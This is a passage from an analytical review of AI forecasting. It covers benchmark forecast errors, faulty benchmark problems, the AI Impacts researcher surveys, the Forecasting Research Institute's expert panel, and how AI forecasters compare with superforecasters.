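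The forecasts outside the benchmarks were worse. The survey asked for the combined annualised revenue (one month's revenue times twelve) of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. The median forecast was $16 billion, and the result was $30.4 billion. Only 58% of forecasters' 80% intervals contained the result. Again the starting figure was out of date. The survey gave a total of $4.7 billion, based on OpenAI's revenue in August 2024, but the actual total at the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. The median forecast implied that revenue would multiply by 3.4, which would have given about $22 billion from the correct starting figure. Stale data therefore account for almost half of the error in proportional terms. The rest came from underestimating growth, as revenue actually multiplied by about 4.8.

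Respondents overestimated public concern. They expected 2% of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, but about 0.6% did.

Four more questions asked whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models were, and these were the hardest to settle. OpenAI replaced its rating scheme in April 2025 and dropped persuasion as a category, so nobody could settle the persuasion question. In May, Binksmith and colleagues expected to declare the question on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks ambiguous too, but the final results list it as a "yes". The median respondent had given that outcome a 30% chance. The median forecasts on the three settled questions have an average Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than always saying 50%. Without that question the score is 0.14, so whether the crowd appears to have had any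 skill depends on the organisers' ruling on it.

Survey respondents who expected human-level machine intelligence by 2030 also forecast benchmark scores about as accurately as those who expected it later. People can expect similar scores next year even if they disagree about how much a high score means. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* notes this result, but also remarks that the accurate benchmark forecasts would "naively" suggest that AI is on track for the respondents' median date of 2030. Those forecasts can't support 2030 over a later date if people who expected a later date made equally good ones.

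The 2026 edition asks about benchmark scores, revenue, how much AI speeds up work, and public opinion. It closed on 25 January 2026, and its questions resolve at the end of the year. Cotra, who placed third in the 2025 survey, published her own forecasts on 14 January. After underestimating revenue the year before, she predicted $110 billion for the same three companies. She called this about a fivefold rise, but it is 3.6 times the $30.5 billion she gave for December 2025.

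In Planned Obsolescence's *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* (2026), she wrote that by early March she considered one of her technical forecasts, for METR's time horizon, much too conservative. She had also predicted that AI would not be able to write a paper fit for a top mathematics journal by the end of the year. In Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), she says she decided that this forecast had failed, then found the case more ambiguous than she had assumed. Forecasters turned to benchmark scores largely to avoid such ambiguity.

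### Why percentages mislead

A percentage score can't go below 0% or above 100%, so equal gains in points don't represent equal progress. One correction is to use odds, the number of tasks solved for each one failed. A system that scores 5% solves one task for every 19 it fails. At 10% it solves one for every nine, which multiplies its odds by 19/9, or about 2.1. Multiplying the odds by the same factor raises a score of 50% to about 68%, and a score of 90% to 95%.

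The log-odds of a score *s*, written as a fraction, are

log-odds = ln(*s* / (1 − *s*))

Each of those three improvements adds 0.75 to the log-odds. If a system's odds grow by a constant factor each year, its log-odds rise in a straight line, while its percentage score follows an S-shaped curve, rising slowly, then quickly, then slowly again. A forecaster can extend the straight line and convert the result back into a percentage. If a score rises from 5% to 10% in one year, the same growth in the odds would add nine points the next year, while someone who looks only at percentages might expect about five.

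The correction also changes the ranking of past errors. The AI 2025 forecast for OSWorld missed by almost twice as many points as the one for SWE-bench Verified, but both were off by a factor of about 1.75 in odds. The OSWorld forecast was too low and the SWE-bench Verified forecast was too high. The Cybench forecast remains the worst, off by a factor of 2.8.

Using log-odds does not make an extrapolation from too little data reliable. Repeating the first year's jump on MATH in log-odds gives 93% for 2023, almost the same overestimate as a straight line through the percentages. The method also assumes that a perfect system would score 100%. If a tenth of the tasks are impossible because of mistakes in the test, a score of 80.9% means that a system solves about nine feasible tasks for each one it fails, instead of about four. One Manifold trader's forecast for SWE-bench Verified depended on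 the share of faulty tasks. The trader thought the best score would probably pass 90% if 3% of the tasks were faulty, but probably would not if 7% were.

### Faulty tests and the questions that depend on them

OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified in August 2024 to fix an earlier benchmark. It was a human-checked selection of that benchmark's problems, and *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) described it as a more reliable measure. Eighteen months later, in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), OpenAI abandoned it and recommended another test, SWE-bench Pro. OpenAI had audited 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% had tests that reject correct solutions. It also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training.

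That makes at least 82 faulty problems out of 500, or about 16%. A system that wrote a correct fix every time would score at most about 84%, unless it passed some of the faulty tests by luck or by remembering the published solutions. The survey's median forecast of 88% was above that limit, and the result of 80.9% was just below it. Epoch AI reviewed the survey before the audit and doubted that faulty problems were holding scores down, because earlier analyses had put the error rate at 5 to 10%. It also reported that 87% of the problems had each been solved by at least one model, so models evidently pass some of the faulty tests. Even so, the forecast may have been too high largely because faulty problems limited scores, not because the forecasters overestimated progress in coding.

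The audit came too late to affect the AI 2025 question, which concerned scores up to the end of December. Questions still open at the time are harder to settle. Metaculus's *When will models hit 90% on SWE-Bench (Verified Version)* (2024) accepts forecasts until 2061. If companies stop reporting scores, it may never resolve, even though coding systems keep improving. If a company does report 90%, part of the score may come from memorised solutions. Epoch AI now labels the benchmark "Flawed". Epoch's own runs use only 484 of the 500 problems, and in February 2026 it substantially upgraded the software models use to attempt them, so its scores from before and after that date may not be comparable.

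FrontierMath posed a different difficulty because Epoch AI changed the benchmark's contents but kept its name. In May 2026, Epoch AI announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and said it believed most flags were valid. On 12 June it released a second version that addressed errors in 42% of the problems. *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) reports that the corrected set has 338 problems, 295 of them in the three easier tiers. Scores rose while the ranking of models stayed much the same, according to Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, which relays Epoch AI's announcements.

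The correction mattered little to anyone who only wanted to know which model is best at mathematics, but it changed the difficulty of questions about a particular score while they were still open. In January 2026 Cotra forecast a score of about 80% on the three easier tiers by the end of the year, which meant 80% on the original problems. Manifold's *What will happen in 2026 related to AI* had a market on whether the best score would reach that level. Traders gave it an 86% chance in April and a 99% chance in mid-June, a few days after the correction. Better models may account for some of that increase, but a trader who had bet "no" because of errors in the problems could still lose despite being right about the original test.

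The correction also affects how to read the 2025 results. If a third of the original problems had wrong answers on file, a system that scored 40.7% had solved about 60% of the rest. In that case, the survey's respondents predicted the published score almost exactly but underestimated how good the systems were at mathematics.

Question writers can prevent some of this by naming the version of a test and saying in advance what happens if its owner changes or withdraws it. Keeping the original version leaves the question unchanged, but somebody has to keep running a test known to be faulty. Switching to the corrected version measures ability better, but it changes the question after people have answered it. Cancelling the question avoids both problems, but forecasters lose the feedback that the question was meant to provide.

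Better-written forecasting questions can't make benchmark scores relevant outside the test. Companies work directly on raising their scores on popular benchmarks, and some employ people to do this. RE-Bench's problems are tidy and give quick feedback, unlike real AI research, which may involve millions of lines of code. In 2025, revenue grew faster than respondents expected while benchmark scores came in roughly as forecast, which complicates the common view that benchmarks exaggerate how useful AI is. Forecasters therefore can't correct for the gap between scores and usefulness simply by discounting benchmark progress.

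Epoch AI has since begun to test models on unsolved problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős. Each model gets one attempt per problem, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours. People or AI systems have solved 17 of the problems since the list was drawn up. As of 29 October 2026, Epoch AI (2026) had not evaluated any model with training data recent enough to include any of those solutions. The test has no answer key that could contain errors, and a computer can check the published formal proofs. Solving a problem also produces new mathematics, unlike scoring well on an ordinary benchmark.

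## The AI Impacts surveys of AI researchers

While other forecasters turned to shorter-term questions, AI Impacts kept asking researchers about the distant future in almost the same words. It ran its Expert Survey on Progress in AI in 2016, 2022, October 2023 and December 2024, and published the latest results in September 2026. Because the wording hardly changed, the answers show how researchers' expectations shifted as AI improved. Nobody can check the main forecasts yet, since their dates are still years away.

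The best-known question is about high-level machine intelligence, which AI Impacts defines as the point when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents assume that science continues without major disruption. In 2023 their combined forecast was a 50% chance of reaching this point by 2047. Fourteen months later, the combined forecast was a 50% chance by 2042.

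### Who answered

AI Impacts writes to every author it can reach who published at certain leading venues in a recent year, rather than selecting individual experts. For the 2016 and 2022 surveys, the venues were the machine-learning conferences NeurIPS and ICML. For the 2023 survey, it added three more conferences and a journal.

| Survey | Venues | Respondents | Response rate | 50% chance that machines can do every task | 50% chance that machines can do every occupation |
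|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2 | 352 | 21% | 2061 | about 2138 |
| 2022 | 2 | 738 | 17% | 2059 | 2164 |
| October 2023 | 6 | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 | 2116 |
| December 2024 | 6 | 1,580 | 10% | 2042 | 2098 |

For the 2024 survey, AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses and received 2,052 replies, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report on the results. AI Impacts then removed people it had invited by mistake, which left 1,580. Its *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* calls the 2024 survey the largest of AI researchers at the time, but the 2023 survey was much larger. Some of the apparent fall in the response rate comes from how AI Impacts counted. In 2023 it wrote to 20,066 addresses, but its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) bases the 15% response rate on only the 18,459 that worked. If every address is counted in both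 years, the rate fell from about 14% to 10%.

Low response rates matter if the people who reply differ from those who don't. When Grace (2024) summarised the 2023 results in *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, a commenter objected that researchers who were unworried about AI might never have opened the survey. AI Impacts answers in its *FAQ* that the invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", that it paid people to take part, and that about 95% of those who answered any question reached the end. Respondents who had barely thought about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines gave a median 5% chance of human extinction or a similar disaster, the same as everyone else.

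These are good replies to the charge that worried people inflated the extinction figure, but they are weaker evidence about the dates. Researchers who took their first degree in Asia replied at only 84% of the average rate, and those who did reply expected high-level machine intelligence earlier than others. Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented too, because their employers publish less at the six venues than they used to. Both gaps could make the survey's dates too late. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* warns that surveys of AI researchers may also attract people who are optimistic about their field, which could make the dates too early, and nobody has measured which effect is larger.

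### How far the date moved

The 50% date was 45 years away in 2016, 37 in 2022, 24 in 2023 and 18 in 2024. If progress had matched expectations, the date would have stayed the same and the wait would have shortened by one year each year. That nearly happened between 2016 and 2022, when the date moved only two years earlier. It moved much more between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, and ChatGPT was released between them.

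AI Impacts also tripled the number of venues in that interval, so different respondents could account for some of the jump. The later move from 2047 to 2042 is easier to interpret because AI Impacts invited authors from the same six venues both times, although a smaller share of them replied. (The 2022 date itself is uncertain by a year. Portfolio gives 2059, while the journal article on the 2023 survey, which Korzekwa co-wrote, implies 2060.)

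Respondents' forecasts about occupations also moved earlier, by 48 years between 2022 and 2023 and another 18 years by 2024. The median answer to AI Impacts' general question about the risk of extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment rose from 5% in 2023 to 10% in 2024. The share of respondents who wanted AI development to go much more slowly rose from 5% to 9%.

### Asking for a year or for a probability

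AI Impacts asks some respondents for the years in which the chance of high-level machine intelligence will reach 10%, 50% and 90%, and asks the others for the chance that it will exist by each of three set dates. Respondents are assigned to these versions at random, so the two groups should give roughly the same forecast.

In the 2016 survey, researchers' forecasts depended on how the question was worded, although the wording should have made no difference. Those asked to name the year by which the milestone had a 50% chance of being reached gave a median answer of 40 years away. Those asked for the probability of reaching it within 40 years put it at 30%. If the chance were equal in every year, that 30% would imply a wait of about 78 years for a 50% chance, nearly double the first group's answer.

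AI Impacts combines the two versions by turning each person's three answers into a curve. It uses the gamma distribution, a family of curves that start at zero today and rise towards 100%. Two adjustable numbers set how steep the curve is and how far it stretches, and AI Impacts chooses the pair that comes closest to the three answers. If *Fᵢ(t)* is the fitted probability from respondent *i* that the machines will exist within *t* years, the combined forecast from *n* respondents is the average

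*F(t)* = (*F₁(t)* + *F₂(t)* + … + *Fₙ(t)*) / *n*

and the published date is the year in which *F(t)* reaches 50%.

This date is the year by which the respondents' average probability reaches 50%, not the date that the middle respondent gave, although writers often call it the researchers' median. If half of the respondents thought there was a 90% chance by 2047 and half thought there was a 10% chance, the published date would be 2047, although nobody gave that year a 50% chance. Individual researchers do disagree widely, and the single date doesn't show how much.

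The curve can also produce dates that the respondent never considered. Suppose someone gives a 10% chance within 10 years, 19% within 20 and 34% within 40. A gamma curve with an equal chance in every year fits those answers almost perfectly and reaches 50% after about 66 years. But the respondent gave no answer beyond 40 years, and another family of curves could fit equally well and give a different date. AI Impacts (2024) published a report by Tom Adamczewski on how to analyse these answers, and now offers a reanalysis of the 2023 data with open-source code.

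### Every task or every occupation

The gap between forecasts for tasks and for occupations is even larger. AI Impacts asks when machines will be able to do all tasks better and more cheaply than people, which it calls high-level machine intelligence, and when every occupation will be fully automatable. Because occupations consist of tasks, the second date should be no later than the first. But it was 69 years later in the 2023 survey and 56 years later in the 2024 survey.

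The question is about what machines could do, whether or not anyone uses them, so resistance to automation from employers, unions or regulators should not explain the gap. According to Portfolio, the researchers behind the survey don't know why the gap is so large and suggest that differences in definition and format explain part of it. The order of the questions may also contribute, because forecasting several particular occupations before all occupations could bring the hardest jobs to mind.

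The blogger thezvi, in *AI Impacts Survey*, called the 2023 results "full of contradictions". That is fair, and it limits how the dates can be used. Both 2042 and 2098 come from the same survey, and a government would act very differently depending on which date it planned around. The 56-year gap is more than ten times the five-year shift since 2023 that attracted attention. The direction of that shift is more trustworthy than either date, because it appears in both sets of answers. The inconsistency came to light because AI Impacts kept both questions and reported the discrepancy openly.

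### Narrow milestones

Respondents also forecast when AI will be able to do specific tasks (39 in the 2023 survey), and some of these forecasts can already be checked. In 2016, researchers expected AI to translate languages about as well as a fluent amateur by 2024 and to write good high-school essays by 2026. Language models could do both by 2023. The 2016 respondents also expected AI to drive trucks by 2027, so that forecast can soon be checked.

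Grace and her colleagues have claimed that the 2016 survey did a "fairly good job of forecasting" milestones, according to Jimmys Post's *There's a 5% chance of AI causing humans to go extinct*. In the same article, Émile Torres of Case Western Reserve University says that many AI experts "don't have a good track record". Neither claim comes with a score. The survey questions don't specify a source or judge to settle them, and a task counts as feasible if a leading laboratory could build a system for it within a year, even if none chooses to. This makes it hard to show that AI has missed a milestone, though easy to show that it has reached one.

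*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), the preprint on the 2023 survey, lists three milestones that researchers gave at least a 50% chance of being reached by 2028: building a payment-processing website from scratch, downloading and fine-tuning a language model without help, and creating a song indistinguishable from a new one by a popular musician. AI has probably reached the first two. RE-Bench's problems include fine-tuning, and systems did well on them in 2025. By April 2026, the longest time horizon that METR had measured at 80% success was about three hours. The song milestone is harder to judge because the result depends on which listeners compare which songs.

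### The mathematics forecast

The 2024 survey's most striking failure is probably its forecast of when AI would solve a major unsolved math problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. According to *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026), the combined forecast gave AI a 50% chance of doing so by about 2054. In September 2026, the month AI Impacts published the survey, OpenAI claimed that one of its models had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a Millennium Prize problem about the equations of fluid flow.

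Mathematicians had not validated that proof by 24 October 2026, and Todd thinks validation could take several years. The Clay institute waits at least two years after publication before it considers awarding a prize. On 6 October, OpenAI released 722 more manuscripts by the same model. Many include proofs that a computer can check, but OpenAI has warned that the others may contain errors.

The survey's respondents may therefore prove wrong by 28 years, but the Navier–Stokes claim alone isn't enough to show that yet. The other results might be enough, because the survey gives Millennium problems only as an example of a long-standing problem. That depends on how important a problem has to be to count, and AI Impacts has no procedure for deciding.

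A 50% chance by 2054 also leaves some probability for earlier years. If the respondents had thought the chance was equal in every year, they would have given about 4% to a solution by September 2026. If the proof holds, that is a bad forecast, with a Brier score of 0.92. Todd, who was arguing in early 2025 that AI might match humans by 2030, also gave a low probability to such a result, 7% by the end of 2027.

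The forecast also fits poorly with the rest of the survey. Researchers expected machines to beat people at every task by 2042 but to need another 12 years to solve a famous mathematical problem. Both could be true, since machines could surpass human mathematicians and still be unable to solve the problem. But human mathematicians sometimes solve long-standing problems, and it would be odd for machines that were better at everything to take 12 years to solve their first. The 2054 figure may also come from fewer people than the survey's size suggests. In 2023, AI Impacts sent most questions to between 5% and 50% of respondents. If it did the same in 2024, between about 80 and 790 people answered this one.

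### What repetition added

By asking the same questions in each survey, AI Impacts found that researchers' expectations changed sharply after 2022. It can't tell whether individuals changed their minds, because it invites researchers who published in a different year each time and, unlike a panel study, doesn't follow individuals from one survey to the next. The move from 2047 to 2042 could mean that most researchers shortened their forecasts a little, that a few shortened them a lot, or that newcomers to the field expected faster progress than the people they replaced.

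Respondents also do not learn from their errors in any systematic way. AI Impacts does not collect explanations of past misses or send respondents scores, so someone who answers twice gets no feedback beyond what is in the news. AI Impacts says there is little reason to think the forecasts are highly reliable. It values them partly because they disprove the idea that nobody who works in AI worries about catastrophe.

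AI Impacts published the 2024 survey so late that it lost much of the benefit of surveying often. The results appeared 21 months after the researchers answered, and in October 2025 AI Impacts was still describing them as "coming soon". The researchers answered in the month OpenAI announced o3, before the release of any of the 2025 and 2026 models. Anyone who reads 2042 as the current view of AI researchers is therefore relying on answers from before most of the recent progress. Portfolio says the age of the data doesn't reduce their significance, but that may be true only for the history of opinion.

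The news site Cybernews ran a more recent but much smaller survey, questioning 103 AI researchers between 1 and 9 October 2026, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. It found that 22.3% thought artificial general intelligence already existed and another 24.3% expected it within two years. Just over half thought it would take a fundamental breakthrough. Cybernews defined it as a system that handles a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, which is much easier to achieve than beating people at every task, including physical ones, at lower cost. The answers therefore don't show how far AI Impacts' date would have moved since December 2024.

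## The repeated expert panel of the Forecasting Research Institute

The Forecasting Research Institute surveys the same people each time, whereas AI Impacts draws up a new list of researchers for each survey. The institute has surveyed its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) almost every month since June 2025 and plans to continue for at least three years. It can see who was right when a question resolves and who changed their mind when it repeats a question.

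In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (LEAP), Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) say they wanted to fix the weaknesses of earlier research, which had mostly surveyed narrow groups once, with loosely worded questions about distant dates, and had paid people the same whether or not they were right. The institute's own 2022 tournament already had precise questions and rewards for accuracy, but it ran only once, its first scores came out three years later, and few of its resolved questions concerned what AI systems could do. LEAP covers only AI, and its first questions fell due at the end of 2025.

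### Who answers, and how

The institute looked for experts policymakers would be likely to consult. When the panel launched publicly in November 2025, its 339 experts were computer scientists, economists, employees of AI companies and policy researchers. About 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public answer the same questions for comparison. Not everyone takes part in every wave. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025) covers 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public.

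Most of the experts the institute identified are not on the panel. About 7% of those on its expanded lists had completed a survey by the launch, from 3.5% in industry to 11% in policy. Murphy and colleagues reweighted the answers so that the panel matched their original lists on known characteristics, and the main results did not change. Reweighting cannot correct for anything the institute didn't record, such as how excited people already were about AI. But the different kinds of expert gave similar forecasts, so the shortage of industry staff probably matters less than it might seem.

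For a quantity such as a benchmark score, panelists give a median and often a 25th and a 75th percentile. They see past data and the resolution rules before they answer, and they write down their reasons. The median expert spent 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys, and the median superforecaster spent 90. The institute ties part of panelists' reward to accuracy.

The intervals were worth collecting because about half of the total variation in expert forecasts in the first three waves came from individuals' own uncertainty. The other half came from disagreement between experts. A panel median alone shows neither. For example, the median forecast was a 60% chance that AI would solve or substantially help to solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2040, but a quarter of the experts gave at least 81% and another quarter gave 30% or less.

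### Forecasts and results so far

Only one of the five questions in the table has reached its resolution date. The other four have early data, some of which already rules out certain outcomes.

| Question | Median forecast | Latest figure | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| US work hours assisted by generative AI, 2025 | 4% (experts) | 5.7% | Date passed |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), best score in 2026 | 14% (experts) | At least 33% | Open, but cannot resolve below 33% |
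| METR's 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | 3.4 hours (experts), 3.5 (superforecasters) | 3.1 hours in May 2026 | Open |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion in July 2026 | Open |
| FrontierMath, best score by end of 2030 | 75% (experts) | 94% in September 2026 | Open, and Epoch AI has revised the test |

The question on work hours shows how much a forecast can depend on the starting figure. The experts expected AI to assist 4% of US work hours in 2025, 8% in 2027 and 18% in 2030, according to the prediction-market question *Share of US work hours assisted by AI in 2027?*. Todd, who joined the panel in August 2025, puts the actual 2025 figure at 5.7%. But the institute had shown panelists a baseline of 2%, from an early version of a study. The later version put the November 2024 share at between 1.6% and 6.6%, and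 Murphy and colleagues now use the midpoint, 4.1%.

The experts had therefore expected the share to double, but it grew by only about 40% from the corrected baseline of 4.1%. If they had expected a doubling from that baseline, they would have forecast 8.2%, which would have been too high by more than their actual forecast was too low. On these figures, the panel underestimated the level of AI use and overestimated its growth. This conclusion is uncertain because the 2025 result falls within the range of estimates for 2024.

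The clearest miss is on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming problems. In the fourth wave, which ran from 20 November to 20 December 2025, the median expert expected a best score of 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 then scored 33% on the problems from the third quarter of 2025. The problem set changes over time and later scores may be lower, but the institute will settle the question at 33% or more. The 2026 forecast was at least 19 points too low, and AI had reached the 2030 forecast about five years early.

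Todd gives a much higher score, 53% by the end of 2025, but doesn't say which problems it covers. According to a reader's comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's post, the set had only 15 problems and GPT-5.2 solved five. On a set of that size, 53% would mean eight solved, so Todd's figure could come from a stronger system on the same problems or from another quarter's set. The two figures are compatible, and both are far above 14%.

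The test's small size also makes the miss look more dramatic than it was. A score of 14% on 15 problems is about two solved, so the median expert was off by about three problems. The reader added that the four best models at the time of the survey had each solved one problem, for a total of three different problems. By that count, GPT-5.2 solved only two problems that no model had solved before.

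FrontierMath is harder to interpret because of the correction in June 2026. The panel forecast a score of 75% for 2030 when the test still had its original problems, some of which were faulty. The 94% that Todd reports for September 2026 is almost certainly a score on the corrected version. But the best score had already reached 40% by the end of 2025, before the correction. Todd's forecast for the end of 2026 was 32%, and he describes himself as more optimistic than most.

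Respondents to the AI 2025 survey predicted the 2025 score almost exactly, though partly because their errors offset each other, and they answered at least six months before the panel did. On this benchmark, the carefully recruited experts did no better than the self-selected survey respondents.

METR's record time horizon, which the eighth wave asked about, has also risen quickly. At 80% success, it was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* notes that on 8 May METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model at 3 hours and 6 minutes. This was above the public's median forecast of 3 hours and within half an hour of the other two groups' medians, with more than seven months of the year left. The survey stayed open until 11 May, so some panelists may have known the result when they answered.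 Todd had forecast 6 hours.

All five figures suggest that the panel expected too little, but they are weaker evidence of bias than they seem, because a record score can only rise. The record may pass a forecast that is too low years before the forecast's date, while a forecast that is too high can't be proved wrong until that date. A check made before the questions close will therefore find mostly forecasts that were too low, even if the panel has no overall bias. The choice of questions also matters, because Todd's review concentrates on subjects that he had forecast himself. He agrees that most forecasters were right to expect no large effects on GDP or employment by now.

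The panel's strict rules will exclude some relevant events. In the ninth wave, the median expert gave a 50% chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. On 12 June 2026, two days after that survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* explains that the question stayed open because Anthropic had already released both models. The rule prevents an argument about resolution, but it also means the panel's score will not reflect this evidence about how soon governments will intervene.

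### What happened when the institute repeated a question

The eighth wave also included the panel's first repeated question. In mid-2025 and again in April and May 2026, the institute asked how AI's impact by 2040 would compare with that of earlier technologies. It used a scale devised by the writer Nate Silver, which puts credit cards at level 7 ("technology of the decade"), electricity at 8 ("century"), agriculture at 9 ("millennium") and the rise of humans at 10 ("epoch"). Panelists assigned probabilities to the levels, and the institute calculated each person's average level.

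Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, which roughly halved the gap between the two groups. The public's average barely changed, from 7.18 to 7.25.

Individual answers changed much more than these averages. About 15% of participants went up by more than one level and 11% went down by more than one, so the changes largely cancelled out. These are big changes, since one level is the difference between electricity and agriculture. Murphy and colleagues note that AI Impacts made a similar comparison in 2022, when it matched respondents to their answers in its 2016 survey.

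It is unclear how many of these people had really changed their views. Someone who answers an abstract question about 2040 may give a different number on a different day for no reason. The institute could measure this noise, and subtract it, by repeating a question after two weeks in which little had happened. The repeated question also can't show whether the panelists became more accurate, because the outcome is 14 years away. The institute had planned to return to old questions from the second year, but its posts on the ninth and tenth waves report only new ones.

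In the same wave, the median expert gave an 80% chance that more than half of the panel would agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. The 2050 date leaves out the 20% chance that the panel does not agree before 2100. Including that possibility lowers the chance of agreement by 2050 from 50% to about 40%.

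The institute's definition requires a system to outperform a strong professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost. AI Impacts' standard is harder because it also covers physical tasks, yet its respondents, who answered 16 months earlier, gave a 50% chance of meeting it by 2042. The choice of respondents, the wording and the method of combining answers evidently still affect the forecast date more than a year of news does.

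### The 23% that was not a probability

The panel's most disputed result came from its first wave. The institute described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI progress by the end of 2030. In the rapid one, AI writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, does years of research in days or weeks, and outperforms any human software engineer. In the launch paper, the average expert gave a 23% chance that the world would most closely resemble this scenario, and a 28% chance for the slow one.

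The institute had instead asked panelists what percentage of their fellow panelists would choose each scenario in December 2030. Four days after the launch, Bouchard (2025) objected in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel"* to how the institute had framed and reported this question.

The distinction can change what an answer means. Suppose one expert is certain that 23% of the panel will choose the rapid scenario. A second expert sees a 23% chance that progress will be so obviously rapid that the whole panel chooses that scenario, and a 77% chance that nobody does. Both can reasonably answer 23%, but the first is sure that the rapid scenario will not win a majority. The average answer doesn't show how many experts of each kind are on the panel.

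Bouchard also noted that the institute's summary had left out the words about the closest match. Panelists have to pick one of the three scenarios even if none fits well, so a vote for the rapid scenario would not mean that AI had done everything in its description.

The institute accepted both points and changed the text, which now says that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario. Copies of the launch paper with the old wording still circulate. The correction removes one piece of evidence for the paper's claim that experts expect much slower progress than the heads of AI companies do, though the panel's other forecasts still support that claim.

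This problem also affects the later waves, in which the institute asked what would happen if progress were slow or rapid. In the ninth wave, the median expert gave a 2% chance of an AI-related catastrophe by 2100 if progress is slow and 10% if it is rapid, where a catastrophe means the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years. Combining these into a single overall risk requires the probability of each scenario, which the 23% doesn't measure. The eighth wave's question on general intelligence avoids this problem. It also depends on what panelists will say, but the institute asked for the probability that more than half of them would agree.

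### AI systems as forecasters

In the fifth wave, the institute asked when AI would beat superforecasters on ForecastBench, its own test of AI forecasting. Epoch AI explains that the test combines "market" questions from sites such as Manifold and Polymarket with "dataset" questions generated automatically from data such as share prices. The systems submit their forecasts before anyone knows the answers, so they cannot have memorised the answers. The median superforecaster expected AI to win by 2028, the median expert by 2030 and the median member of the public by 2033.

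Those dates come from Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, which disputed the institute's description of superforecasters as the most "bullish" group. Good Judgment supplied the institute with superforecasters and sells their forecasts, so it has an interest in the answer. It pointed out many superforecasters had chosen an early date because they thought the test favoured machines. The human scores came from a single exercise in 2024, many questions rewarded quick access to data, and new AI entries arrived every two weeks, so one might eventually win by luck.

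AI systems seem to have matched superforecasters' accuracy but have not clearly exceeded it. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were no longer statistically distinguishable from superforecasters. For the best system, built by Cassi AI, the p-value was 0.41, meaning that a gap at least as large would appear about 41% of the time if the two were equally accurate. The p-values for the entries from xAI and Google DeepMind were between 0.14 and 0.16. Failing to find a difference does not prove that there is none, and the institute warned that its comparison with the 2024 forecasters becomes less reliable over time.

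In scores published since then, superforecasters and the best AI system are almost level. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* describes the institute's newer scale, on which always forecasting 50% earns 50 and perfect foresight earns 100. In the Arabic version of his column *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* (2026), Tim Harford gives 68.9 for superforecasters, 68.8 for the best specialised AI system and 62.8 for the public.

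In reply to the July announcement, Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* said that superforecasters normally work in teams and keep updating their forecasts, whereas those in the 2024 exercise had worked largely alone. The comparison does leave out teamwork and updating, but the institute compares machines with the group's median, which benefits from averaging, rather than with a typical lone superforecaster. One reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future* thought that comparing a single model with such a median was unfair to the model.

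Copying is a more serious problem. On market questions the AI systems can see the current market price, and an earlier model's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it saw. In *The copier line*, Dominus (2026) tested whether any of the 527 forecasters on ForecastBench in August 2026 had improved on those prices and, after allowing for the number of tests, found none that clearly had. Cassi's system and the superforecaster median came closest. Parity on these questions may therefore mean only that both are about as good as the market.

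The objection about old human scores is much weaker now, because Metaculus runs tournaments in which professional forecasters and bots answer the same new questions. In the second quarter of 2025, the ten best bots, as a team, scored 20 points per question below the professionals. *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (Wilson, 2026), published on 2 September, reported a deficit of 1.25 points for the spring 2026 season. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reported a summer deficit of 0.26 points, which is far too small to distinguish from chance. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot. A team of all 274 bots had a deficit of about 12 points, so adding more bots doesn't help if most of them forecast poorly.

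On 5 September 2026 an AI also won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, and other AIs came second and fifth, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. A year earlier, de Neufville had written that language models could not compete with the best human forecasters on social and political questions. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) says he now thinks they are close, though he works with a company that builds AI forecasters.

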